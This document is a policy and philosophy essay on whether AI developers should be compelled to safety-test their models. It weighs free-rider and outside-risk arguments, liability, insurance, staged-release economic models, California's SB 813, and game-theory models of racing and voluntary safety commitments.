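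The argument is ingenious, but it will not convince everyone. A bus has an owner who sets a price for riding it, whereas nobody owns a clean lake or a low risk of disaster. Cullity replies that it is not always wrong to use, without permission, what others have produced. He gives the example of a birdwatcher who camps outside an orchard and declines to buy any fruit. We therefore still need to explain why some takings count as theft. A firm believer in property rights would probably say it is because the owner set a price.

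Cullity does not think people must pay for everything they receive. In his example, a man leaves his shoes outside overnight, and elves repair them beautifully and then send him a bill. The man may refuse to pay, because if fairness required him to pay, it would require everyone to pay for every unrequested service worth its price, and commerce would become so inefficient that nearly everyone would be poorer. Cullity therefore says that refusing to contribute is unfair only if taking part in the scheme leaves the person better off overall, if the general practice that fairness would then require would not make nearly everyone worse off, and if the person is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme by refusing.

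The condition about general practice gives different results for AI depending on how we describe the duty. If developers had to match whatever safety work their rivals chose to do, a rich company could ruin its competitors by running expensive tests that they would have to match. But suppose the duty were to check their own models for a short list of catastrophic dangers. Extending a similar rule to every hazardous industry would probably leave most people better off.

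Cullity also counts only the benefits a scheme aims to produce. If the lone fisherman finds treasure inside one of the healthier fish, he owes the others nothing for it. So if the four companies test to protect the public, the fifth owes them nothing for the commercial advantage it gains from calmer voters, though it may owe them something for the protection it shares with everyone else.

In Cullity's view, the fishermen may not force the lone fisherman to pay. If they were allowed to, anyone with a complaint about unfairness could use force too, and nearly everyone would be worse off than if people left enforcement to the police. But a scheme that is coercive by design may fairly compel people when it meets his conditions. This suggests that a government might be justified in compelling the fifth AI company to test, but that its rivals would not be.

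### Replies open to a developer that stays out

A developer might say that the scheme is not worth its cost. In the earlier example with five developers, all get more from universal testing than they pay except the one that thinks the risks are exaggerated. That developer has a strong reply if its own estimate decides the matter, but Cullity thinks people are unfair when they refuse to pay for goods that they know, or ought to know, are worth paying for. The fisherman may sincerely wish that nobody would clean the lake, but his livelihood depends on the fish, so Cullity calls the wish irrational.

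We cannot so easily dismiss a developer that denies the risks of AI. The fishermen can see their catches shrinking, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and well-informed people disagree about how likely one is. Klosko would release a person with unusual beliefs if the others cannot show that he benefits enough, and he puts the burden of proof on them because the person never asked to join. The others could probably meet that burden sooner for cyberattacks than for a model that escapes human control. On Koltonski's view, the developer's beliefs do not matter, because its data centres rely on a working power grid whether or not it thinks that AI endangers the grid. But the developer relies on the other companies' tests only if those tests help to keep the power on.

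A developer might instead complain that its share is too large. Simmons suggests that people should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits they receive from the scheme. A $30 million test would cost 6% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.1% for one with $30 billion. Equal costs look unfair unless the smaller company gets a far larger benefit relative to its size. A government could exempt the smaller company, or pay for everyone's tests with a levy on revenue.

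The levy shows a weakness in the whole argument. If developers owe only a fair share of the cost, one of them could pay for extra tests of its rivals' models and leave its own untested. It would no longer be free riding, but its model would be as dangerous as before, so few supporters of a mandate would be satisfied. Their demand that it test its own model seems to rest on a duty not to endanger other people.

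A developer that tests by its own methods is in a stronger position than one that does not test at all. It may spend as much as the others do, and it resembles Nozick's resident who refuses his turn because he wants a different programme. But Hart's duty is to follow the rules of the scheme, and spending as much as the others does not fulfil it. Klosko defends this feature of the principle of fairness in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, arguing that a theory of duty has to explain why the state may sometimes substitute its judgement for that of the people it governs, and that the principle can do so. If the other developers let an outsider choose their tests, the one that chooses its own also keeps a privilege that they have given up. Whether this is unfair probably depends on whether its methods work as well as theirs and whether anyone outside the company can check. Under Cullity's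 conditions it would also have to object openly. A developer that quietly skipped the common tests and gave its reasons only when caught would have a much weaker defence.

### The comparison with vaccination

A vaccine protects the person who receives it and often makes that person less likely to infect others. If enough people are immune, the disease spreads less easily, and even the unvaccinated are safer. No one can be excluded from this herd immunity, so people who refuse a vaccine look like free riders.

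Bradley and Navin (2021) argue in *Vaccine Refusal Is Not Free Riding* that this view does not fit what most refusers believe and want. A free rider wants the benefit without the burden, whereas many refusers think the vaccine is a bad idea. Bradley and Navin also think the free-rider model misdescribes the burdens of each option and how a person's choice affects their ability to benefit from community protection. They warn that the model probably distorts the ethics of refusal and may lead to policies that fail.

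The burdens and benefits can differ from those of an ordinary free rider, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose a vaccine cuts a person's risk of infection by 90%, whatever that risk would otherwise be.

| Risk of infection in a year | Few others vaccinated | Most others vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated person | 50% | 5% |
| Vaccinated person | 5% | 0.5% |

Herd immunity reduces the risk of infection by 45 percentage points for someone who refuses the vaccine and by only 4.5 points for someone who takes it. The refuser gains far more from other people's vaccinations, but is still ten times as likely to become infected. Someone who thought the vaccine cheap and safe would therefore have a selfish reason to take it even when most others had done so. Refusing makes sense only for a person who thinks the vaccine's drawbacks outweigh the further 4.5-point reduction in risk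 they would get from taking it.

The figures also raise a problem for the principle of fairness, which is about schemes that benefit the people who contribute to them. If a vaccine worked perfectly, vaccinated people would gain nothing from herd immunity and would produce it purely for others. With an imperfect vaccine like the one in the table, people can both contribute to herd immunity and benefit from it, though they get only a small part of the benefit. In her reply, *Can One Both Contribute to and Benefit from Herd Immunity?*, White (2021) defends one connection between refusing a vaccine and free riding. She suggests that, together with Bradley and Navin's other arguments, it might be a reason to make Covid-19 vaccination compulsory. Navin and Bradley (2022) reject her arguments in *Vaccine Refusal Is Still Not Free Riding*, and the dispute remains open.

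The free-rider label probably suits an AI company better than it suits a person who refuses a vaccine. The person gives up most of the vaccine's benefit, while a developer that skips a safety test gives up little, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public and its rivals. The company is also more likely to have a free rider's motives. It exists partly to make money and may have worked out what it would save by not testing, whereas many people refuse vaccines out of fear or distrust. But Bradley and Navin's point about beliefs would still apply to a developer whose managers sincerely think the tests are useless or harmful.

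The comparison with vaccination also fails because a testing mandate intrudes much less on those it binds. It takes a company's time and money and may force it to reveal secrets, whereas a vaccine mandate puts a substance into a person's body, which many people object to even if they accept the case for vaccination. Some people also cannot be vaccinated for medical reasons. Nobody calls them free riders, and we usually want herd immunity to protect them. A start-up that cannot afford a test has a weaker excuse, because it can decide not to release a dangerous model.

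### Juvshik's argument for regulating AI

In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Juvshik applied the free-rider argument to AI in 2023, just after thousands of researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik compares AI companies to residents of a city that needs a subway, each of whom would rather let the others pay for it. If some companies paused, he argues, the rest could get ahead and later share the benefits of safer and more transparent development. He concludes that goodwill won't be enough and that governments need enforceable rules, backed by heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

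This explains well why a voluntary pause would be unstable, and the same reasoning applies to voluntary testing. It is a weaker argument that companies that refuse are acting unfairly. Juvshik notes that philosophers tend to regard free riding as unethical, but he does not discuss people who never sought the benefit. His subway passenger chooses to board the train, like Cullity's fare-dodger. A company that carries on as before while its rivals become more careful is more like the fisherman, and the dispute is about whether the fisherman does wrong.

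Juvshik also treats different benefits as one. He calls AI a public good because it could diagnose patients and take over dangerous jobs, but companies sell access to their models and can refuse it to anyone who does not pay. The non-excludable good is the lower risk that careful research brings. A company that overtakes its rivals while they pause gains a competitive advantage from their absence, but it is not free riding on their safety work. That advantage may still be a good reason to make a pause binding on everyone.

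He admits that one country's laws would not be enough, since China and Japan could free ride on American restraint. The fairness argument is probably weakest when applied to developers abroad. Klosko distinguishes between people who benefit directly from a scheme and neighbours who get only its side effects, such as a country with fewer border problems because the country next door keeps order. A developer in Beijing or Tokyo could say that American testing helps it only as a side effect, so it has no more duty to join than the neighbouring country has to pay for the police next door.

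## The argument from risk to people outside the industry

If a Tokyo developer's model helps someone shut down a hospital in Ohio, the patients have a complaint against the developer whether or not it owes American companies anything for the tests they run. The patients never agreed to the risk, they get none of the revenue, and they could have done little to protect themselves. On this view, a developer must test its model for much the same reason that a builder must check a crane before swinging it over a busy street.

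The argument would apply even if there were only one AI developer. That developer could not free ride, because nobody else would be testing. In the example with five developers, a test costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each developer and $60 million to the public. With the same figures, a lone developer would skip the test because running it would lose the company $20 million, and the public would miss out on the $60 million benefit.

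### When a test costs more than it is worth to the industry

Suppose the price of a test rises while its benefits stay the same. If all five developers test, the gains in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Cost of each test | Gain of the five developers together | Gain of the public | Gain of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 80 | −150 | 300 | 150 |
| 130 | −400 | 300 | −100 |

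When a test costs 80, a mandate leaves each developer 30 worse off even if all its rivals comply. They are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather nobody tested than everybody did. An agreement among them would fail however many members it required. So the free-rider argument does not support a mandate at this price.

Society still gains from each test, which costs 80 and brings benefits of 110. A developer that skips its test saves a net 70, because it avoids the cost of 80 but gives up the 10 that the test would have been worth to it. Other people lose 100, of which 60 falls on the public and 40 on the developer's rivals. Only an argument that counts the public's loss can justify a mandate here. But the public's 60 would not cover the cost by itself, so the argument must also count the developers' gains.

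When a test costs 130, skipping it saves a developer 120 and leaves everyone else worse off by 100. Neither argument supports a mandate in that case. On these figures, the free-rider argument stops supporting one once a test costs more than 50, and the argument from outside risk stops at 110.

The public could share the cost. If the government paid 40 towards each test costing 80, every developer would gain 10 when all five tested, and the public would still be 20 better off per test. The government would still have to make the tests compulsory, because each developer would be 30 better off skipping its own. Anyone who thinks developers have a duty not to endanger people may also resent paying them to fulfil it, since we don't usually pay factories to keep poison out of rivers.

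### Why the threat of lawsuits may not be enough

A government could let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would test whenever the test was worth more to society than it cost, and no official would have to choose the tests. Liability of this kind also costs little until something goes wrong, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that regulators have not thought of.

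But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a $30 million test, with the repairs that follow, would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The test saves society $100 million on average. A company worth $20 billion would have to pay for the whole disaster, so it has good reason to test. A company worth $2 billion can lose only that much, so the test saves it just $10 million on average, and it does better financially by skipping the test.

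Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm. An attacker might use several models and ordinary hacking tools, then delete the records. If victims could identify the responsible company only a quarter of the time, the test would save even the richer company just $25 million, which is less than the test costs. Courts could try to correct this by awarding four times the damage, but the company would then need $80 billion to pay.

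Some harm may come too late for a lawsuit. A criminal could use a model to design a pathogen and release it years later, after the time limit for a claim has passed or the developer has gone bankrupt. Managers who expect to have left by then have less reason to worry about such harm.

Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes, would help with the first problem because the insurer would pay what the company could not. But insurers would have to be willing to sell enough cover. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related claims from their corporate policies.

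### A model of testing and release

Guerreiro and colleagues examine when a government should control testing and release instead of charging developers for the harm they do. The latest version of their paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their model has a single developer, a large population and two periods. The developer has already built an AI system. Each person who uses the system benefits from it but also does a little harm to everyone, including people who never use it. Nobody knows how great that harm is.

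In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or only to a limited number of users, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. The more people use it, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer can sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

A beta test exposes outsiders to some of the danger, unlike the tests described so far, which take place before the public gets the AI system. A beta test can therefore be too large as well as too small. The economic model also leaves out any fixed cost of testing, so it cannot be used to judge whether a $30 million laboratory test is worth the money.

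Let *u* be the value of the system to each user after subtracting any harm to that user, *N* the number of people, and *h* the harm that one person's use is expected to do to each member of the population. The developer suffers a multiple *χ* of that harm, where *χ* is 1 if it suffers as much as an ordinary person and 0 if it does not suffer at all. It releases the system to everyone immediately if

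*χ* × *h* ≤ *u*,

whereas immediate release is best for society only if

(*N* + *χ*) × *h* ≤ *u*.

The developer and the government use different estimates of *h*, and the government's is usually higher. But even if they agree on *h*, the developer ignores the harm to the other *N* people. If *χ* is 0, the developer never tests and will release anything people are willing to pay for.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people would each pay $100 for the system in each period, and the developer bears none of the harm. The government thinks the total harm done by each user is equally likely to be $20 or $280, which averages $150. Releasing the system to everyone would lose society $50 million on average, while a test on 1,000 people would lose only $50,000 on average. If the test reveals the harm, society can then release the system only if the harm is $20, which gives it an even chance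 of gaining $80 million. Testing is better for society, but the developer would rather sell to everyone and collect $100 million.

A law that required only the test would not solve the problem. The developer would learn that each user does $280 of harm, but would keep selling because it would still earn $100 from each one. The Illinois Act has a similar weakness, since it lets a company decide which test results should stop a release.

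### What liability adds, and where it fails

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Liability works like a Pigouvian tax that a company pays after the harm has happened. If the developer in the example shared the government's beliefs and had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay $150 for each user and earn only $100, so it would test first and withdraw the system if the harm turned out to be $280. Guerreiro and colleagues show that full liability produces the best outcome in their model when both sides hold the same beliefs.

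The result changes if the developer is more optimistic and thinks the chance of the worse outcome is 20% instead of 50%. It then expects to pay only $72 per user, so it releases the system to everyone without a test. It does this because it sincerely expects to pay for less harm than the government expects, not because it is trying to escape its responsibilities.

Limited liability leads to the same result even when both sides agree on the odds. If the developer can never pay more than it earns from sales, the worse outcome costs it $100 per user instead of $280. Its average payment falls to $60, so it again releases the system untested.

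The government could instead estimate the harm itself and collect that amount as a tax before release. A tax of $150 per user would stop the developer from selling to everyone at once. But in the model, an optimistic developer would still want a larger test than is best for society, because it expects good news. To correct for this, the government would have to know how optimistic the developer was. The developer could then reduce its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was, an unusual case of the false signals Samuelson described.

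### The two-stage release policy

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the government should control release directly:

1. It lets the developer release the system to everyone if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it limits the first release to a set number of users. It chooses that number by comparing the likely value of the information with the net harm of exposing one more user.
2. Once the results are in, it allows a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, and otherwise makes the developer withdraw the system.

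The government does not need to know what each developer believes. The model assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as the government, so they all want to sell at least as much as the limit allows and end up selling exactly that much. The policy also works when developers have limited liability.

It requires that a release can be undone. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the government allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot take it back. Laboratory tests would be especially useful in such cases, since they can reveal dangers before anyone outside has a copy.

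Developers sometimes restrict a release without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. In their model, a developer does this only if it expects its own share of the harm to exceed what users will pay. A real company might expect such a share because of the damage to its reputation, but a company with less of a reputation to lose would have less reason to hold back.

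### How the recommendation changed

The paper first appeared in November 2023, and its advice has changed considerably since then. In the January 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer also choose how novel to make its system, and assumed that more novel systems carry more uncertain risks. They found that testing and government approval together were not enough, because the developer would still build something too risky. Full liability solved the problem. When liability was limited, adding compulsory tests came close to the best outcome without requiring approval for release. The only drawback of this combination was that it delayed systems that were safe enough to release at once.

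That solution assumed that both sides held the same beliefs and that a test revealed the harm exactly, so a developer that went on to sell a very harmful system knew it would lose all its revenue. By September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues had dropped both assumptions and recommended testing with government approval, as with new medicines. They described this as second best because developers would still choose designs that were too risky. A government could threaten to reject every design except the ideal one, but the threat would not be credible because, once a company had built a system that did more good than harm, the government would have a reason to approve it.

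In the March 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues treated the system as already built, and testing with approval now produced the best outcome. The 2026 version keeps this result. The result is narrow because the model leaves out the developer's choice of design, and with it the problem of risky designs. A real developer decides what to build knowing what rules it will face. That seems a good reason to keep some liability alongside a testing mandate, since a company that expects to pay for harm has more reason to build something safer.

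### Objections to the argument

Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and so does keeping a large dog. If people could forbid every risk they had not agreed to, people could do very little. A supporter of a mandate therefore has to explain why the risk from an untested AI model is different.

One answer is that the law already makes people reduce serious risks when they can do so at a reasonable cost, which is why drivers need working brakes. Drivers also endanger one another to a similar degree, and most of them gain from being allowed to drive, whereas a hospital patient poses no comparable danger to an AI company. This reply is fair, but it gives up the idea that a lack of consent settles the matter, since it justifies a test that costs 80 in the example but not one that costs 130. If a model would do more harm than good and a test would cost more than it was worth, the government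 should forbid the release rather than require the test.

Other critics accept that developers owe the public reasonable care but do not want the law to prescribe a test, because lawmakers may choose a poor one and companies may then do nothing more. Senators have discussed such a duty of care. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) regard rules set in advance as rigid and rules applied afterwards as blunt, and they see an opportunity in rules aimed at a stage in between. They also distinguish the stage a rule targets from the stage at which regulators check compliance.

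This is a good objection to writing a particular test into law, but a weaker one to requiring tests at all. A developer can hardly take reasonable care over a danger it has not looked for. And if courts enforce the duty only after somebody has been hurt, it has all the weaknesses of liability. A law could instead require developers to provide evidence before release that a model is acceptably safe against named dangers, and let them decide how to produce that evidence.

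The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how large the risk is. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Their disagreement matters for the model because Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the government's beliefs, so their policy is best only if the government's estimate of the harm is sound. If the government greatly exaggerated the danger, its policy would hold back useful systems and still count as optimal in the model.

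Disagreement does not by itself favour release, however. In the example with a million users, testing first costs society about $28 million in lost benefits during the first period if the optimistic developer is right, while skipping the test costs about $50 million if the government is right. The government can withdraw a harmful system in the second period either way. Someone with no idea which of them is right should therefore prefer the test. Skipping it makes sense only if the developer is at least 64% likely to be right. A longer delay or a more valuable system would lower that threshold, while irreversible harm would raise it.

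### Opting out with an equally safe model

The public has reason to care how dangerous a model is, but little reason to care how much its developer spent making it safe. Suppose a developer spends $2 million removing virology from its training data, and its model is then as unlikely to help someone grow a pathogen as its rivals' models are after $30 million of testing and repairs. If that is the danger the tests are meant to reduce, the public is equally safe with either approach, and the developer has a good case for an exemption.

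The free-rider argument would not settle this case. Rivals could complain that the developer enjoys the same public goodwill for a fifteenth of the cost, and the developer could reply that it has contributed just as much to safety. Who is right depends on whether a fair share means an equal cost or an equal result, and we cannot determine that from economics.

A developer that claims an exemption should have to prove its claim, because the people at risk cannot check it. The proof will often involve some kind of test. For example, a model trained without virology data might still work out dangerous methods from general biology, and the obvious way to find out is to try it. An exemption would therefore normally release the developer from a prescribed test but still require it to produce evidence.

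An exemption is easier to defend for a model that closely resembles one that testers have already examined and is no more capable. The policy of Guerreiro and colleagues also exempts a system from testing when the government judges its expected harm to be low enough. If developers made that judgement themselves, the optimistic ones would exempt models that ought to be tested.

Illinois's exemption for start-ups looks weaker by this standard. It depends partly on revenue, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a very large model is. A company with low revenue may also be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster, so the threat of lawsuits gives it less reason to be careful than a richer rival has.

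A developer that moves abroad has no case for an exemption, because its model can harm people in other countries just as easily. A government may still be unable to make the developer comply. Guerreiro and colleagues, who model only one country, say that harm across borders makes international cooperation essential.

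## The argument for voluntary schemes that reward members

A government that cannot force a developer to test may still be able to make testing worthwhile for that developer. Olson saw two remedies for free riding, compulsion and separate rewards. Supporters of voluntary schemes accept that developers free ride, but they prefer to address it with rewards, by reserving some benefits for developers that test.

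In the example with five developers, each is $20 million better off skipping its $30 million test. A reward of more than $20 million per release, open only to developers that test, makes testing the better choice whatever the others do. No developer gains by waiting for others to commit, as it might under the agreement that needs four members. A reward of $26 million would also bring in the sceptical developer that values each test at only $5 million, without anyone having to find out whether its doubts were sincere. If taxpayers funded that reward for all five developers, they would pay $130 million and the public would gain $300 million.

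Effective rewards would also weaken the fairness argument for a mandate, because Arneson's version of the principle applies only where separate private benefits cannot get people to join.

### Rewards that outsiders cannot have

Legal protection is one such reward. When somebody sues a developer over harm from a model, the court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A law could tell courts to presume that it did if the model had passed an approved audit, unless the victim proves otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption"). Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over a release to cost it $60 million on average, and the presumption would halve that. The protection is then worth $30 million, which is enough to make the developer test. A company with few assets has less to lose in court, so the same protection might be worth only $5 million to it. The companies least deterred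 by lawsuits therefore also have the least reason to want the protection. The presumption would also make it harder for people harmed by an audited model to win compensation.

Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that have not tested their models. Cloud computing providers, for example, already normally have to pass a common security review, FedRAMP, before they can sell to the American federal government. If a contract would bring a developer $30 million in profit, that alone justifies the test. The taxpayer pays nothing extra unless the excluded developer had the better or cheaper product. But this only influences developers that want to sell to the government, and only if officials are willing to turn away a model they would like to have.

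Insurers can charge careful companies less or refuse to cover careless ones. Trout gives the example of cyber insurers that require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at log-in. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that a policy covering a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI damage would cost about 6–10% of the maximum payout. At 8%, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million. A 25% discount for passing a test would save the developer $6 million, which only partly offsets the $20 million it loses by testing. A developer can also go without insurance if the law allows it.

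A certificate is valuable if customers care about safety but cannot judge it themselves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, suggest that a developer might struggle to win users' trust if a rival could show that it had been evaluated more reliably. However, customers mostly pay for their own safety. A bank might pay more for a model certified not to leak its data, but it has little commercial reason to pay for assurance that the same model won't help a stranger grow a pathogen. Bova and colleagues also expect developers to pay more to evaluators they think will judge them favourably, which would make the certificate less informative.

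Developers in a voluntary scheme can also share safety knowledge only with each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though few details are public. Felstead lists other things developers could share, such as test methods, computing power for safety work and the job of attacking each other's models to find weaknesses. If access to the other members' methods cut the cost of a test from 30 to 15, a developer would lose only 5 by testing, and a modest insurance discount would make testing worthwhile.

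Reserving safety knowledge for members can make the public less safe. If members discover a filter that stops a model from giving out dangerous recipes, an outsider without it will release a more dangerous model. The more useful the knowledge is, the better it works as a reward and the more harm members do by withholding it. Withholding pooled incident reports poses the same problem.

Felstead adds that companies may avoid working together because they fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Regulators could see an agreement to delay releases as a restriction on output. Until 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on when competitors could collaborate, and Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what AI companies may do. Felstead points out that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if it would fail in court. So a voluntary scheme may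 still need an antitrust exemption, or at least clear legal guidance.

### California's SB 813

California has come close to offering legal protection in return for an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the bill's successive versions. An early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given a developer sued over a certified model a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care.

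Lawmakers removed the presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court might well have considered such an audit even without this provision. If the audit lowered a developer's expected legal costs from 60 to 55, the reward would be worth only 5.

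What remains is mostly a process for approving auditors. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay them at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework" in its press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

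California's law will therefore help a developer find a competent auditor but gives it little new reason to look for one. The law may matter more if others reward developers for using an approved auditor. An insurer could offer them a discount, and a government department could refuse to buy from developers that don't use one. Another state could also require audits, as Illinois will from 2028, and accept the auditors California has approved.

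### A model of racing and promising

Supporters of voluntary schemes also argue that even a perfectly enforced mandate would slow every developer, delaying some untested models that are not very dangerous for little benefit. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use a mathematical model of a race to argue, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, that voluntary promises avoid this problem.

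Two developers race to finish an AI system and win a large prize, such as control of a market. A safe developer takes every precaution, which costs money and takes time. An unsafe one takes none and works *s* times as fast. If both follow the same strategy, they share the prize on average. If only one is unsafe, it finishes first and wins the whole prize, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

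In most simulations, Han and colleagues make an unsafe developer 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and set the prize at 10,000 for a race that takes a safe developer 100 rounds. The table shows roughly what each developer gains per round, leaving out the small costs and sales during the race.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
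|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

When the chance of disaster is 20%, both developers do better by racing than by being careful, because the time they save is worth more than the risk. At 50%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, racing is a poor choice against a careful rival.

Two safe developers gain 100 per round between them, and two unsafe ones gain 150 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Being safe is therefore better for the pair once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whichever strategy does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe behaviour does better only when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers end up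 unsafe although they would gain more if both were safe.

Suppose that safe developers punish any unsafe rival by slowing it down. In one set of simulations, the punishment reduces the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own speed by 0.3. This makes developers safer in the dilemma zone, but it also makes them safe at many lower levels of risk, where both would have gained more by racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only developers in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know how risky a new technology was before anyone had much experience of it.

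Their alternative is to let developers promise before the race to act safely, in an agreement that holds only if both promise. A developer that breaks the agreement can be slowed as a punishment, while one that openly declines it can take any risk it likes. Han and colleagues simulate populations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. When the risk is low, players who decline to promise and race openly become more common. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the successful players make the promise, keep it and punish those who break it. At higher risks, most players act safely without any agreement.

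The promise works in the dilemma zone partly because players who make it act safely only when their rival has promised too. They race against everyone else, so an outsider cannot profit from their caution, which is in effect a club good. Among real companies, this would be an alarming way to discourage free riding, because the public would face two dangerous models instead of one. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which these players act safely even without an agreement, and report similar levels of safety.

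The scheme depends heavily on punishment. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players make the promise, break it and still do well. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results. If it punishes more gently, there is less over-regulation but also less safety in the dilemma zone.

The model has only two developers, so an agreement either includes both or does not exist. It therefore cannot represent the earlier example, in which a fifth developer stays out while the other four test. Han and colleagues expect the same lessons to hold for larger groups, but they leave agreements among many developers to future work.

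### Harm that the race model leaves out

In Han's model, a disaster happens to the developer, and the "society" that does better when companies race consists of the two companies. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as low. This may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but nobody would accept a 30% chance of a power cut or an epidemic.

We can add the missing harm. Suppose a disaster also costs outsiders *h* times the value of the prize. Being safe is then better for everyone together once the chance of disaster exceeds

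(1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *h*).

If an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, the threshold falls from 33% to 17% when outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, and to about 3% when they lose nine times as much. The developers behave as before because their own gains have not changed. If the chance of disaster is 10% and outsiders would lose nine times the prize, both developers will openly decline to promise anything, and the voluntary scheme will let them race.

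Bova and colleagues make this objection, calling voluntary agreements "ignorant of externalities". One of them, Han, was also an author of the original proposal. They conclude that where AI harms outsiders, such agreements could supplement government targets that apply to every company but cannot replace them.

They study a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and makes every developer hire a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them. The regulators compete for customers and decide how to check the developers they take on. Good regulators cost more to run than bad ones. In the main simulations, good regulators catch 60% of unsafe developers and bad ones catch none.

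Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails to reward good work. Developers can see which regulator is watching them, so they behave safely when they face a good one. The good regulator then catches nobody and loses 1 on each developer, while a bad one breaks even. Regulators stop investing in better methods, and developers become unsafe again.

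Instead, Bova and colleagues would pay every regulator 1.2 per company and take the money back from any regulator that missed something it should have caught. A good regulator whose customers behave safely earns 0.2. A bad one earns nothing, because its customers take advantage of it and it loses the payment. For this to work, the government needs its own way of finding out what regulators have missed. SB 813 provides for removing bad auditors but does not set up state testing that would expose their mistakes.

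In the same model, direct government regulation makes developers safer than a regulatory market does, but it also slows them more when the risk is low. Over-regulation matters less as the harm to outsiders grows. If that harm is 20% of society's benefit from having new AI sooner, a regulatory market improves welfare much more than it does when outsiders are not harmed. With larger harms, Bova and colleagues no longer consider over-regulation an important concern.

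Neither paper contains data on real companies. Both assume that players learn mainly by copying successful players, and Bova and colleagues admit that large AI companies may plan further ahead than that. The models help to show what a voluntary scheme would need to work, but not whether the industry would provide it.

### Trout's compulsory insurance

Trout would leave most of the rules to a private body but make every leading developer join. A few frontier companies would have to insure themselves against named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a biological weapon attack, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. The insurer could not exclude those dangers from the policy, although insurers usually do. It would set the price and decide what a developer had to do to get cover.

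The mandate would also bar companies from using a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. Trout thinks the largest AI companies would otherwise insure themselves this way and carry on as before. Smaller companies might then be unable to get cover, since he expects the ordinary insurance market to fail for policies much above $500 million.

Trout would therefore encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers and returns any surplus to them. If they failed to agree, the government would make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual's members would share the cost of each other's disasters, so they would have good reason to watch each other and to pay for safety research. Trout expects either body to have a monopoly, which he sees as an advantage. In a competitive market, an insurer that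 pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that charges less because it did not share the cost.

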